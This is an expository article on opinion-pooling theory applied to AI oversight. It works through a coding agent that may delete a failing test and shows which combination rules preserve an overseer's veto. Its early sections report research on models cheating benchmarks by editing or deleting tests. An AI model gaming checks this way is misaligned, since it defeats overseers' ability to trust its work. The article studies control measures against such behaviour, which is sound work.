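# Combining an overseer's policy with a model's policy: what the theory of opinion pooling says

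## The two policies and what their combination must preserve

Opinion pooling is the mathematical theory of merging several probability distributions into one. Statisticians and philosophers developed it for groups of people who disagree. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, start from three epidemiologists who put the chance that polio will disappear by 2030 at 20, 60 and 70 percent, and ask what single figure the group should use. The plain average is 50 percent. A geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities of polio disappearing and not disappearing add up to one, is about 49 percent. The choice of rule makes little difference here, but it matters a great deal when one member of the group gives some possibility no chance at all and another gives it a good chance.

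Many methods for controlling AI systems merge distributions over actions in the same way that opinion pooling merges distributions over facts. One distribution represents a trusted overseer, another describes a trained model's behaviour, and the system acts according to the merged distribution. The overseer's distribution usually has properties that the overseer wants to keep, such as zero probability for certain actions, probabilities that match real frequencies, and low expected harm. Whether the merged distribution keeps these properties depends on the combination rule, and theorems about pooling answer much of that question in advance.

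### Policies as distributions

A policy is a probability distribution over actions or outputs, given a situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the text the model has produced so far. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat such a model as an agent whose possible actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole reply, so the model also defines a policy over whole replies. For an agent that works in steps, each step can be treated as an output.

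The model's policy, m, is the distribution of the system whose behaviour someone wants to limit. Developers can sample from it and usually read its probabilities directly. The overseer's policy, o, is harder to obtain because people don't have explicit probabilities in mind.

One source for the overseer's policy is demonstration, which means recording what a person does across many situations, then counting the choices or training a second model to imitate them. Another is a model that people have reason to trust. To stop image and text generators from reproducing copyrighted works, *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses as its standard a "safe" model that had never seen the work in question. The paper also suggests a model trained on a small, carefully vetted dataset. Written rules are a third source, and the least complete. A rule against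 deleting tests sets the probability of that action to zero but doesn't specify how to divide the rest among the other actions. Someone has to add a convention, such as spreading the probability evenly over the permitted actions, or removing the forbidden ones from the model's policy m and rescaling what remains.

Demonstrations show what the overseer would do, whereas rules show what the overseer would permit, and either can include actions the other excludes. A cautious engineer may never write a clever one-line patch but still be happy to accept one. The same engineer may readily delete an obsolete test but never allow an automated agent to do so. A zero in a policy built from demonstrations may therefore mean only that the occasion never arose, while a zero that comes from a rule is a prohibition. If o describes what the overseer would do, a probability of 0.30 is a frequency. If it describes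 what the overseer would permit, the values are most naturally chances of approval, perhaps 1 for a careful fix and 0.9 for a quick one. Those do not add up to one, and once they are rescaled into a distribution, they can no longer be read as chances of approval. Anyone who combines o with m should know which reading applies, since some of the conditions below make sense under only one of them.

### A coding agent and a failing test

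Take a coding agent that faces a failing test. It can make a careful fix, make a quick patch, ask for help, or delete the test. In that order, let the two policies be

o = (0.50, 0.20, 0.30, 0)

m = (0.30, 0.40, 0.05, 0.25)

The overseer usually does the job properly, asks for help in three cases out of ten and never deletes the test. The model most often makes a quick patch, rarely asks for help, and deletes the test a quarter of the time.

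The numbers are invented, but the behaviour has been documented. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists modifying or deleting tests among the known ways a trained policy can earn reward without doing the task. To measure how often models cheat, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests in standard coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so that a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54 percent of one set of these tasks, despite instructions to stop and point out faulty tests. When the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on that set, they did so mainly by editing the tests.

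Newer measurements vary widely. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models reached their answers without doing the work in roughly one in eight runs, and that OpenAI's GPT-Sol did so in half. In *TasteVal* (2026), an automated auditor flagged none of the official submissions from current frontier models. The researchers credit this partly to prompts and environments designed to discourage such shortcuts. So 0.25 is plausible for some models in some settings and far too high for others.

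The low probability of asking for help matters as much as the deletion of tests. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. If the combined policy keeps the agent from deleting tests but also from asking for help, it loses something the overseer wanted.

### Measuring the distance between policies

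The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions p and q,

KL(p||q) = the sum, over all outputs y, of p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is the expected log-ratio of p to q when the outputs come from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Outputs with zero probability under p add nothing to it. If any output has positive probability under p but zero under q, the divergence is infinite.

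The order of the two distributions therefore matters. In the example, KL(o||m) is about 0.65, using natural logarithms, because the overseer's habits are somewhat unusual for the model but none is impossible. KL(m||o) is infinite because the model sometimes deletes the test and the overseer never does. A penalty on KL(m||o) would rule out deletion, while a penalty on KL(o||m) could allow a good deal of it. Vyas and colleagues also use a stricter measure, the maximum KL divergence, which takes the largest log-ratio over all outputs instead of the average.

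### Four ways to pool

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average. With weight w on the overseer, between 0 and 1,

linear pool(y) = w · o(y) + (1 − w) · m(y)

Equal weights give (0.40, 0.30, 0.175, 0.125). A system can run this pool by tossing a coin to decide whether o or m chooses the action, which is why Lee and colleagues compare it to a random dictatorship. The overseer's prohibition applies only when the coin picks o, so half of the model's deletions go through.

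The geometric pool, also known as the logarithmic pool, averages by multiplication:

geometric pool(y) = o(y)^w · m(y)^(1 − w) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. With equal weights, the numerators are the square roots of o(y) · m(y), which are 0.387, 0.283, 0.122 and 0. They add up to 0.793, and dividing by that sum gives probabilities of about (0.49, 0.36, 0.15, 0). Deletion stays at zero for any positive weights because its numerator has a zero factor.

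Minimizing an average KL divergence also yields these two rules. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the linear pool is the distribution q that minimizes the average of KL(o||q) and KL(m||q), and the geometric pool is the one that minimizes the average of KL(q||o) and KL(q||m). Because o gives deletion zero probability, KL(q||o) is infinite for any q that allows it, so the geometric pool cannot allow deletion.

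The multiplicative pool multiplies the policies in full, relative to a base distribution b:

multiplicative pool(y) = ( o(y) · m(y) / b(y) ) / Z

With b uniform, the products are 0.15, 0.08, 0.015 and 0, which rescale to about (0.61, 0.33, 0.06, 0). The careful fix now has a higher probability than under either policy alone. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend this kind of increase for people who hold separate private evidence, because when several experts reach the same view independently, the group has reason to be surer than any one of them. The base distribution b represents what the members shared beforehand. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show for yes/no questions that failing to divide by b counts this shared starting point twice, unless it is even odds. A model trained on the overseer's own demonstrations fits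 the assumption of separate evidence badly, since much of its agreement with the overseer comes from the same evidence.

The minimum pool takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output:

minimum pool(y) = min( o(y), m(y) )

This gives (0.30, 0.20, 0.05, 0). The total, 0.55, is the overlap of the two policies, meaning the amount of probability on which they agree. Vyas and colleagues make up the remaining 0.45 by rescaling, which gives about (0.55, 0.36, 0.09, 0). Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, instead assign the missing probability to abstaining. In the simplest case of their method, the system would return no action on 45 percent of such tasks.

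| | Careful fix | Quick patch | Ask for help | Delete the test | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's policy o | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Model's policy m | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.25 | – |
| Linear pool | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.125 | – |
| Geometric pool | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0 | – |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0 | – |
| Minimum pool | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |
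| Minimum pool, rescaled | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 | – |

All of these rules except the linear pool let either member, including the model, block an output. Vyas and colleagues use this to remove memorized text. In one of their examples, two models each reproduce a different memorized work half the time and otherwise behave identically. The geometric pool and the rescaled minimum both remove the two works and leave exactly the common part. In the coding example, the same mechanism works against the overseer. The model rarely asks for help, so the probability of asking drops from 0.30 to 0.15, 0.06 or 0.05, depending on the rule. If the model never asked for help, the combination would never ask either.

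Zeros can also leave the combined policy undefined. If the overseer only ever asked for help and the model never did, every product and every minimum would be zero, and they could not be rescaled into probabilities. Dietrich and List avoid the problem by defining geometric and multiplicative pooling only for distributions without zeros. This restriction is reasonable for opinions about the climate but awkward when the zeros are the overseer's prohibitions. The minimum pool with abstention is still defined when every minimum is zero, and the system then always abstains.

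### Conditions to preserve

The combination preserves a hard veto if it gives probability zero to every output that has probability zero under the overseer's policy o. In the example, the linear pool fails this test because it gives deletion a probability of 0.125, while the other pools pass.

Exact zeros are rare in practice. A language model normally ends in a softmax, a function that turns each token's score into a positive probability. An overseer's policy represented by such a model therefore has very small probabilities where a rulebook would have zeros. Suppose o gave deletion a probability of 0.001 and lowered the probability of asking for help by the same amount. The minimum pool would leave deletion at 0.001, and the multiplicative pool would leave it very close to that. The geometric pool would raise it to about 0.02, and the linear pool to more than 0.125.

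The soft veto covers such cases. It survives, for a stated number R, if the combination makes no set of outputs more than R times as likely as the overseer does:

combination(S) ≤ R · o(S), for every set S of outputs

Checking single outputs is enough, because the bound for a set follows by adding up the bounds for its members. Vyas and colleagues use this condition with the allowance stated in bits, so k bits correspond to R = 2^k. Kalai and colleagues use a version for several models that compares against the safest few, without anyone needing to know which those are. With the original o, the smallest R that works is 1 for the minimum pool with abstention, about 1.6 for the multiplicative pool, and about 1.8 for both the geometric pool and the rescaled minimum. In each case, the quick patch is the output that determines this value. No finite R works for the linear pool. The condition does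 not require anyone to list the harmful outputs beforehand, but it protects only as well as the overseer's own policy does. For example, if the overseer deletes one test in ten, R = 2 allows a system that deletes one in five.

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. If o predicts what the overseer would do and is calibrated, the overseer asks for help in 30 percent of tasks like the one above. If all tasks were like this one, every pool in the table would understate that frequency, and the linear pool would come closest, at 0.175. On the permission reading, calibration means that the overseer approves nine in ten of the actions given a 0.9 chance of approval.

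A test that looks only at the most probable action cannot detect such errors. Tammet and colleagues give the example of two reports, 0.3 and 0.8, on a yes/no question. The average is 0.55, the geometric pool 0.57 and the multiplicative pool 0.63, so all three lead to the same decision at a threshold of one half. In the coding example, the careful fix is the most probable action under o and under every pool, including the pool under which the test is deleted in one case out of eight.

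A cost limit, finally, is a ceiling on expected cost. Each output y has a cost c(y), and the sum of combination(y) · c(y) over all outputs must stay below a stated level. A limit on the probability of harm is the special case in which harmful outputs have a cost of 1 and all others 0. Suppose a quick patch has a cost of 1, a deletion 10 and the other actions 0. The overseer's policy then has an expected cost of 0.20, the linear pool 1.55, the geometric pool 0.36 and the multiplicative pool 0.33. Under a ceiling of 0.25, the geometric pool breaks the limit even though it keeps the hard veto, because it makes quick patches more common than the overseer's policy does. The minimum pool with abstention stays at 0.20 if abstaining has a cost of 0, but a team that gets no answer on 45 percent of its tasks may assign abstaining a higher cost.

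If no cost is negative, a soft veto limits the combination's expected cost to R times the overseer's. This guarantees that the combination stays within a given cost limit only when the overseer's own expected cost is at most 1/R of that limit.

### Where such combinations occur

Developers combine policies during training when they fine-tune a model for reward and penalize its KL divergence from a fixed reference policy. The reference policy takes the place of o in the formulas, but it is often an earlier version of the same model and may not represent an overseer.

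At generation time, a system can run two models and combine their logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. A logit is the logarithm of a probability up to a constant, so a weighted average of two models' logits yields exactly the geometric pool of their next-token distributions, as Lee and colleagues point out. Guidance extends this by steering generation with the difference between two models, often giving one a negative weight.

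The models in an ensemble have equal standing. *CUSP* (2026) applies a linear pool with equal weights to several models that answer questions about images, after grouping their free-form answers by meaning. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combines language models' forecasts by linear pooling and by a weighted sum of log-odds, with coefficients learned from past forecasts. None of these models is entitled to forbid anything, so the linear pool's failure to preserve vetoes is less of a defect than it would be with an overseer.

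In shared control of robots, a person steers a wheelchair or a robotic arm while software proposes movements, and a controller merges the two. The result depends on whether the controller merges distributions or commands. If the person's policy is to pass an obstacle on the left and the software's is to pass it on the right, an equally weighted linear pool of the policies goes left or right with equal probability. Averaging the two steering commands instead sends the wheelchair straight into the obstacle, an action to which neither policy gave any probability.

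## Choosing the rule: what the axioms allow

There are infinitely many ways to merge two distributions, so we can't choose one by comparing them all. Researchers have mostly written down properties that an acceptable rule should have, called axioms, and then proved which rules have them. Dietrich and List note that the axioms may single out one family of rules, leave several, or leave none, in which case someone has to drop an axiom. Elkin and Pettigrew describe their own list of axioms as closer to a wish list than to a coherent set of demands. An overseer who wants a hard veto runs into this problem, because the only rule that satisfies both a veto and the most familiar axioms ignores the model.

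### Five axioms

Each axiom below comes with an example from the coding agent, which can make a careful fix, make a quick patch, ask for help or delete the test. In that order, the overseer's probabilities are o = (0.50, 0.20, 0.30, 0) and the model's are m = (0.30, 0.40, 0.05, 0.25). An event is any set of outputs, such as "the agent changes some file".

- Unanimity: if all members have the same distribution, the combination is that distribution. If o and m were identical and both asked for help 30 percent of the time, the combined agent would too.
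- Zero preservation: if every member gives an event probability zero, so does the combination. If neither policy ever emails the client, the combined agent never emails the client.
- Eventwise independence: the combined probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. The chance of a careful fix depends on the 0.50 and the 0.30, however each policy divides up the rest.
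- External Bayesianity: updating every member on the same evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then updating. If both members learn that no quick patch exists, it makes no difference whether they learn it before or after the merger.
- Individualwise Bayesianity: the same holds for evidence that reaches only one member. If the overseer alone hears that quick patches have been breaking the build, the result is the same as if the group had heard it after pooling.

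These axioms represent evidence as a likelihood function L, which assigns each output y a positive number L(y). Updating a distribution means multiplying the probability of each y by L(y) and rescaling. In the limiting case where L(y) is zero, the evidence rules y out completely.

A hard veto is stronger than zero preservation because the overseer's zero alone makes the pooled probability zero. Zero preservation applies only when every member assigns a probability of zero.

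### Which rules satisfy them

Dietrich and List credit the main theorem about linear pools to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981). Suppose there are at least three possible outputs and the rule has to work for every combination of distributions, including those with zeros. Then the linear pools with fixed weights are the only rules that satisfy both eventwise independence and zero preservation. The theorem also holds with unanimity in place of zero preservation.

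The proof starts from eventwise independence, which gives each event A its own function D_A that turns the members' probabilities for A into the combined one. If two events A and B cannot both happen and leave some third possibility open, their probabilities add up, so the function for "A or B", applied to the sum of the members' probabilities, must equal D_A plus D_B. When every member gives B probability zero, zero preservation removes D_B from the sum, so the function for "A or B" is the same as D_A. By the same argument, it is also the same as D_B. All events therefore share one function D, and D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y), where x and y are the members' probabilities for A and B. The only such functions with no negative values are weighted sums, and the weights must add up to one because the combined probabilities do. The proof needs the third possibility to take up the remaining probability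 so that x and y can vary freely, whereas with only two outputs the probability of one fixes the probability of the other.

The theorem also rules out different weights for different events. A developer might want to give the overseer full weight on deletions and half weight on everything else. In the example this gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.175 and 0, which add up to 0.875 instead of 1. Rescaling would make them add up to 1 but break eventwise independence, since every probability would then depend on all the others.

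Geometric pools satisfy external Bayesianity and unanimity. Shared evidence multiplies both o(y) and m(y) by L(y), and the pool raises these factors to the powers w and 1 − w. Their product is L(y), so updating before pooling gives the same result as updating afterwards. The linear pool is not externally Bayesian. With equal weights, it gives deletion a probability of 0.21 if both members learn that no quick patch exists before pooling, and 0.18 if they learn it afterwards. In either order, the geometric pool gives 0.76 for the careful fix and 0.24 for asking for help.

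Rules other than fixed-weight geometric pools also have these two properties. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) characterized the whole class, as Dietrich and List explain. It includes geometric pools whose weights vary with the distributions, as long as shared evidence leaves the weights unchanged. With two members, w may therefore depend on the ratios o(y)/m(y), up to a common factor, because shared evidence cancels out of them. Further axioms would make fixed weights the only option, but Dietrich and List consider those axioms technical and not compelling in themselves.

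Dietrich and List proved that multiplicative pools are the only rules that satisfy individualwise Bayesianity, provided that no distribution contains a zero. The proof uses the fact that updating the uniform distribution with any distribution as the likelihood function produces that same distribution. It starts with a group whose members all hold the uniform distribution, and P0 is their combined result. Giving the first member private evidence with likelihood o changes that member's distribution to o. By the axiom, the combination becomes P0 · o, rescaled. Doing the same for the second member with m gives P0 · o · m, rescaled, which is a multiplicative pool. If the members started from a shared distribution b, P0 must be proportional to 1/b, which explains the division by b in the formula.

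The geometric pool weakens private warnings. Suppose the overseer alone learns something that makes a quick patch ten times less suitable. If the whole group learned this after pooling, an equally weighted geometric pool would give the quick patch a probability of 0.05. When only the overseer's distribution changes, the probability is 0.15, because the factor of one tenth enters as its square root. The multiplicative pool gives 0.05 in both cases. However, when both members receive the same warning, the multiplicative pool counts it twice and lowers the probability too far.

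The multiplicative pool also violates unanimity. If the model were a perfect copy of the overseer, a multiplicative pool with a uniform base would give about (0.66, 0.11, 0.24, 0), so the combined agent would ask for help less often than either the overseer or the model would alone.

For pools with positive weights on both members, a fixed base distribution and at least three outputs, the results are as follows, wherever the formulas are defined:

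| | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative | Minimum, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Zero preservation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Eventwise independence | yes | no | no | no |
| External Bayesianity | no | yes | no | no |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | no | no | yes | no |
| Hard veto for the overseer | no | yes | yes | yes |

### What a veto costs

The theorem about linear pools implies that a rule satisfying eventwise independence can give the overseer a hard veto over three or more outputs only by ignoring the model's policy. A hard veto includes zero preservation, so by the theorem the rule must be a linear pool with some fixed weight w on the overseer. If the overseer forbids an output y that the model sometimes produces, the combined probability of y is (1 − w) · m(y), which is zero only if w = 1. Since w is the same for every output and every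 pair of policies, the combination is always o. No such rule can also give the model a veto, because w would have to be both 1 and 0.

A very high weight does not avoid this. With w = 0.99, the agent in the example still deletes the test in one case out of 400. Setting w to 1 only when the two policies conflict does not help either, because the weight would then depend on the rest of the two distributions, which eventwise independence forbids.

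The geometric pool can combine a veto with real influence for the model because it does not satisfy eventwise independence. Suppose the model never deleted the test and asked for help 30 percent of the time instead, so that m = (0.30, 0.40, 0.30, 0). Neither member's probability for the careful fix changes, but its probability in the equally weighted geometric pool drops from 0.49 to 0.40. In the original example, the veto removes probability from deletion, and rescaling spreads it over the other actions, including the careful fix.

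McConway proved that eventwise independence is equivalent to requiring that the result not depend on which events are under consideration. A rule without it can therefore give different answers when someone describes the same actions more finely. Suppose the careful fix can be written in two ways. The overseer gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, which add up to its original 0.50, and the model gives them 0.05 and 0.25, which add up to its original 0.30. Pooling the versions separately with the geometric rule gives the careful fix a total of 0.39 instead of 0.49, even though each policy's total probability for it is unchanged. The quick patch rises to 0.42 and becomes the most probable action. Likewise, a model that words its requests for help differently from the overseer would lower the combined chance of asking for help. Anyone who uses a geometric pool therefore has to decide first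 what counts as one output.

There are other ways to avoid weighted averaging. The theorem does not apply when there are only two outputs, so a gate that either permits or blocks a deletion could permit it with the smaller of the two members' probabilities. This rule is not a weighted average, but it satisfies eventwise independence and unanimity, and it keeps the agent from deleting anything the overseer would never delete. The minimum pool with abstention treats each ordinary output separately, but the theorem does not cover it because it violates zero preservation: the system may abstain even though neither member ever would.

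The theorem becomes more restrictive when probabilities are limited to a finite grid, such as multiples of one tenth. Dietrich and List cite work by Bradley and Wagner showing that, under certain conditions, eventwise independence and unanimity then allow only rules in which one member decides everything, even when no veto is required.

### Where vetoes begin among the generalized means

The linear pool, the geometric pool and the rescaled minimum all belong to one family, which makes it possible to see where vetoes begin. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe the family with a single parameter τ (tau). For two members, the formula is

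combination(y) = ( w · o(y)^τ + (1 − w) · m(y)^τ )^(1/τ) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. At τ = 1 this is the linear pool. As τ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric pool, at −1 it is a harmonic mean, and as τ goes to minus infinity it becomes the rescaled minimum. With equal weights, the coding example gives:

| τ | Rule | Careful fix | Quick patch | Ask for help | Delete the test |
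|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +∞ | Maximum | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 2 | Quadratic | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 1 | Linear | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | – | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0 | Geometric | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0 |
| −∞ | Minimum, rescaled | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |

The hard veto holds exactly when τ is 0 or less. Above 0, an output that the overseer forbids has weight (1 − w)^(1/τ) · m(y) before rescaling, which is positive but shrinks quickly as τ falls. At τ = 0.1, the probability of deletion is about 0.0003. The probability of asking for help also falls at every step down the table. Within this family, a stricter veto makes the combined policy less likely to do things that the overseer does but the model rarely does.

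Chan and colleagues derive the family from a measure of distance called the α-divergence (alpha-divergence):

D_α(q||p) = ( 1 − the sum over y of q(y)^α · p(y)^(1 − α) ) / ( α · (1 − α) )

As α approaches 1 this becomes KL(q||p), and as α approaches 0 it becomes KL(p||q). They proved that the generalized mean with τ = 1 − α is the only distribution q that minimizes the weighted average of D_α(q||o) and D_α(q||m). At the minimum, the derivative of this average with respect to q(y) is the same constant for every output, so q(y)^(α − 1) is inversely proportional to the weighted sum of o(y)^(1 − α) and m(y)^(1 − α). Solving for q(y) gives the formula above. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) had already proved the corresponding result for continuous quantities in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*.

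The derivation explains why vetoes begin at τ = 0. When α is 1 or more, breaking a veto makes the divergence from q to o infinite, as it does with the geometric pool's KL divergence. When α is below 1, the penalty is finite, and enough weight on the model can overcome it.

It does not show that any of these rules is right. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows that the linear pool also minimizes the average squared difference from the members' probabilities, so quite different measures of distance can lead to the same rule. Pettigrew holds that such results support no philosophical conclusion on their own. They extend an argument someone already has for a measure of distance or for a rule. An overseer who wants a hard veto has such an argument, because the veto requires a measure that becomes infinite when the combination breaks it. This limits α to 1 or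 more but does not determine its value.

The soft veto gives a reason to prefer values of τ below 0. Suppose the overseer gives some output a tiny but nonzero probability. Before rescaling, a generalized mean with negative τ never exceeds w^(1/τ) times that probability, whatever the model does. This factor is 2 for the equally weighted harmonic mean and 1 for the minimum. The geometric pool has no such ceiling, because it multiplies the overseer's probability by (m(y)/o(y))^(1 − w), which grows without limit as o(y) shrinks. Rescaling divides the pooled values by Z, so the protection is weaker when the two policies overlap very little. When the overseer gives deletion a probability of 0.001, the harmonic pool raises it only to 0.003 after rescaling, and the geometric pool raises it to 0.02.

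Chan and colleagues found that consensus-seeking rules such as the product also beat probability averaging in text-generation tasks, though the accuracy of the text doesn't show whether a rule preserves vetoes.

### Whether every member can gain

Lee and colleagues judge pools by whether the members are better off in them. They treat each member's distribution as describing its goals, and measure the member's welfare by the log-probability it gives to the output that occurs. They choose this measure because language models are trained to maximize the log-probability of text. A member gains from a pool if its expected log-probability is higher when the pool chooses the output than when the member chooses alone. The main theorems require every distribution to give every output a positive probability.

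Under this measure, no linear pool can make some members better off without making others worse off. The members' gains, weighted by their pooling weights, sum to the members' average entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) minus the pool's entropy, minus an average KL divergence. A mixture of different distributions always has higher entropy than its components have on average, so the sum is negative and at least one member must lose.

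Geometric pools cannot help every member either when there are only two outputs, as with a gate that only permits or blocks an action. If a member gives one output probability p and the pool gives it x, the member's gain is (x − p) · log( p/(1 − p) ). A member therefore gains only if the pool gives the member's favoured output a higher probability than the member does. A geometric pool of two different distributions lies strictly between them, so if both members favour the same output, the less confident one gains and the more confident one loses. If they favour opposite outputs, both lose.

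With three or more outputs, every member can gain. In the construction by Lee and colleagues, all members strongly favour a common default, and each has a rare alternative that the others almost rule out. For example, two members might have the distributions (0.899, 0.100, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.001, 0.100). Their equally weighted geometric pool is about (0.978, 0.011, 0.011). Each member's expected log-probability rises from −0.33 under its own distribution to −0.20 under this pool, but falls to −0.56 under the linear pool.

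Such gains are not guaranteed. Lee and colleagues prove that for some groups, no choice of positive weights lets every member gain. In the coding example, the equally weighted geometric pool makes both sides worse off, lowering the overseer's expected log-probability from −1.03 to −1.10 and the model's from −1.22 to −1.38. If the overseer's policy is itself a geometric pool of several reviewers, it can also gain as a whole while one of the reviewers loses.

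This notion of welfare has a serious weakness as a criterion for oversight, because a member's expected log-probability is highest when the pool always picks that member's most probable output. By this measure, the overseer in the example would be better off, at −0.69, if the agent always made a careful fix and never asked for help. The mutual gain in the three-output case has the same source, since the pool cuts each member's rare alternative from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If the overseer's rare alternative were asking for help, its near disappearance would count as a benefit. A gain in this sense therefore does not mean that the pool has kept what the overseer wanted, although the impossibility of mutual gain under linear pooling is still a real result about conflicting goals.

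### Beliefs and choices

One may object that these axioms were made for beliefs and do not carry over to policies. Three epidemiologists who disagree about polio are assigning probabilities to a matter of fact, but when an overseer and a model differ over how to repair a test, both policies may be reasonable, and there may be no fact about which action is "true". Dietrich and List draw a related distinction between epistemic reasons for a pooling rule, which concern evidence and truth, and procedural reasons, which concern fair representation of the members. They hold that linear pooling has only procedural support. That support is weak here, since an overseer and a model are not equals with a claim to fair shares of the decision.

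The objection is stronger against some axioms than others. Unanimity is easier to defend for choices than for beliefs. With beliefs, independent agreement can justify greater confidence, which is the usual defence of multiplicative pooling. But if o and m only describe how often each action should occur, there is nothing to become more confident about, so when the two policies are identical there is no reason to act differently from them. This counts against the multiplicative pool. The argument for greater confidence applies only if each distribution expresses a belief about which action is best.

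Zero preservation also remains reasonable, except for the actions of stopping or asking a human. If neither policy would ever take an action, it is hard to see why their combination should. But two members who would each confidently take different actions may have good reason to stop or ask once their disagreement is visible, even though neither would have done so alone.

Eventwise independence loses most of its appeal for choices between actions. Its defenders want each question settled by opinions on that question, and they want to keep whoever sets the agenda from influencing the result. But actions compete for the same probability. When a veto removes one, its share must go to the others, so their probabilities have to depend on what else was available. A better condition for choices is the weaker one that the relative probability of two actions should depend only on how the members rate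 those two. Every generalized mean meets it. The problem of different wordings remains, though, and is a good reason to regret losing eventwise independence even for choices.

External Bayesianity carries over in part. A filter that removes outputs has the same mathematical form as evidence, and so does a reward that makes some outputs more probable and others less. Under the axiom, a developer gets the same result by applying the filter or reward before or after combining the policies. But if the overseer learns that the test is obsolete, deletion may go from forbidden to preferred. No likelihood function can make that change, because a forbidden output has probability zero, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero. The overseer has to supply a new policy, and the axiom does not constrain how the two policies change.

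Of the axioms, individualwise Bayesianity depends most on interpreting policies as beliefs. Multiplying the effects of private evidence makes sense when the evidence bears on a common question and the sources are independent. Policies that describe habits or preferences do not meet these conditions.

The theorem about linear pools does not apply on the permission reading, because chances of approval need not add up to one. Suppose the overseer would always approve careful fixes and requests for help, approve quick patches with probability 0.9, and never approve deletions. If the model proposes an action and the overseer approves or rejects it, the probabilities of approved actions are 0.30, 0.36, 0.05 and 0, and the remaining 0.29 is the probability that the proposal is rejected. Each action's probability depends only on the model's probability and the overseer's chance of approval for that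 action, the veto holds, and the model still has influence.

The proof that an average with a veto gives the overseer all the weight still holds despite this objection, because it uses only arithmetic and applies whether the numbers express beliefs or choices. The objection does change which axiom to drop. If the case for eventwise independence is weak when policies choose actions, it is reasonable to give up that axiom to get a veto.

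### Matching the rule to the situation

A rule can satisfy attractive axioms and still be wrong for a particular pair of sources. Tammet and colleagues (August 2026) specify how two reports on a yes/no question arise, calculate the true probability and check which rule gives it. Averaging is exact when the reports describe alternative cases and only one case applies. Their example is a question about "Cambridge", where one report assumes the English city and the other the city in Massachusetts. Multiplicative pooling, with a correction for the shared starting point, is exact when the reports rest on independent evidence. Geometric pooling is exact when both sources have the same evidence, or when each reports log-odds twice as large as its evidence justifies.

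They then measured the cost of using the wrong rule by the extra logarithmic loss per question, in bits:

| How the reports arise | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two alternative cases applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Both sources double their log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

A loss of 0.089 bits accumulates over repeated bets. After ten rounds, a gambler who staked money according to the average would have about 54 percent of the wealth of one who knew the true probabilities, and after a hundred rounds, about 1/478. Across these three settings, the geometric pool has the smallest worst-case loss.

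Using the wrong rule also affects decisions about oversight. Tammet and colleagues simulated a system that sends an answer for human review when the combined probability of a fault is high enough. When the evidence was independent and a review counted as one fifth of the loss from a fault, both the average and the geometric pool gave a loss of 0.182 per answer, compared with a minimum of 0.165.

Real pairs of overseers and models probably fall between these settings, sharing some evidence but not all. Tammet and colleagues tested a half-shared case, in which both sources saw one common observation and each saw another of its own. They multiplied both sources' log-odds by the same coefficient, which gives the geometric pool at 0.5 and the multiplicative pool at 1. The best coefficient was 0.6, but a loss of 0.044 bits remained because the right correction differed from one question to the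 next. Removing that loss would require knowing which evidence the sources share.

These experiments cover only two sources, yes/no questions and known ways of generating the reports, so they give no direct ranking of rules for policies over many actions. They do help clarify what an overseer's zero means. Where averaging is exact, a zero from one source means only that the event cannot happen if that source's case applies. The event may still happen in the other case, so the average should give it some probability. An overseer who forbids deleting tests normally intends the ban to hold in both cases, so the conditions under which averaging is correct are not met.

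## Setting the weights so that a veto keeps its force

A hard veto, where the overseer gives an option a probability of exactly zero, survives in a geometric pool at any positive weight on the overseer, but language models almost never output exact zeros. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the softmax gives the distribution that maximises expected score plus an entropy bonus. As a token's probability approaches zero, the bonus per unit of added probability grows without limit, so every token gets some probability.

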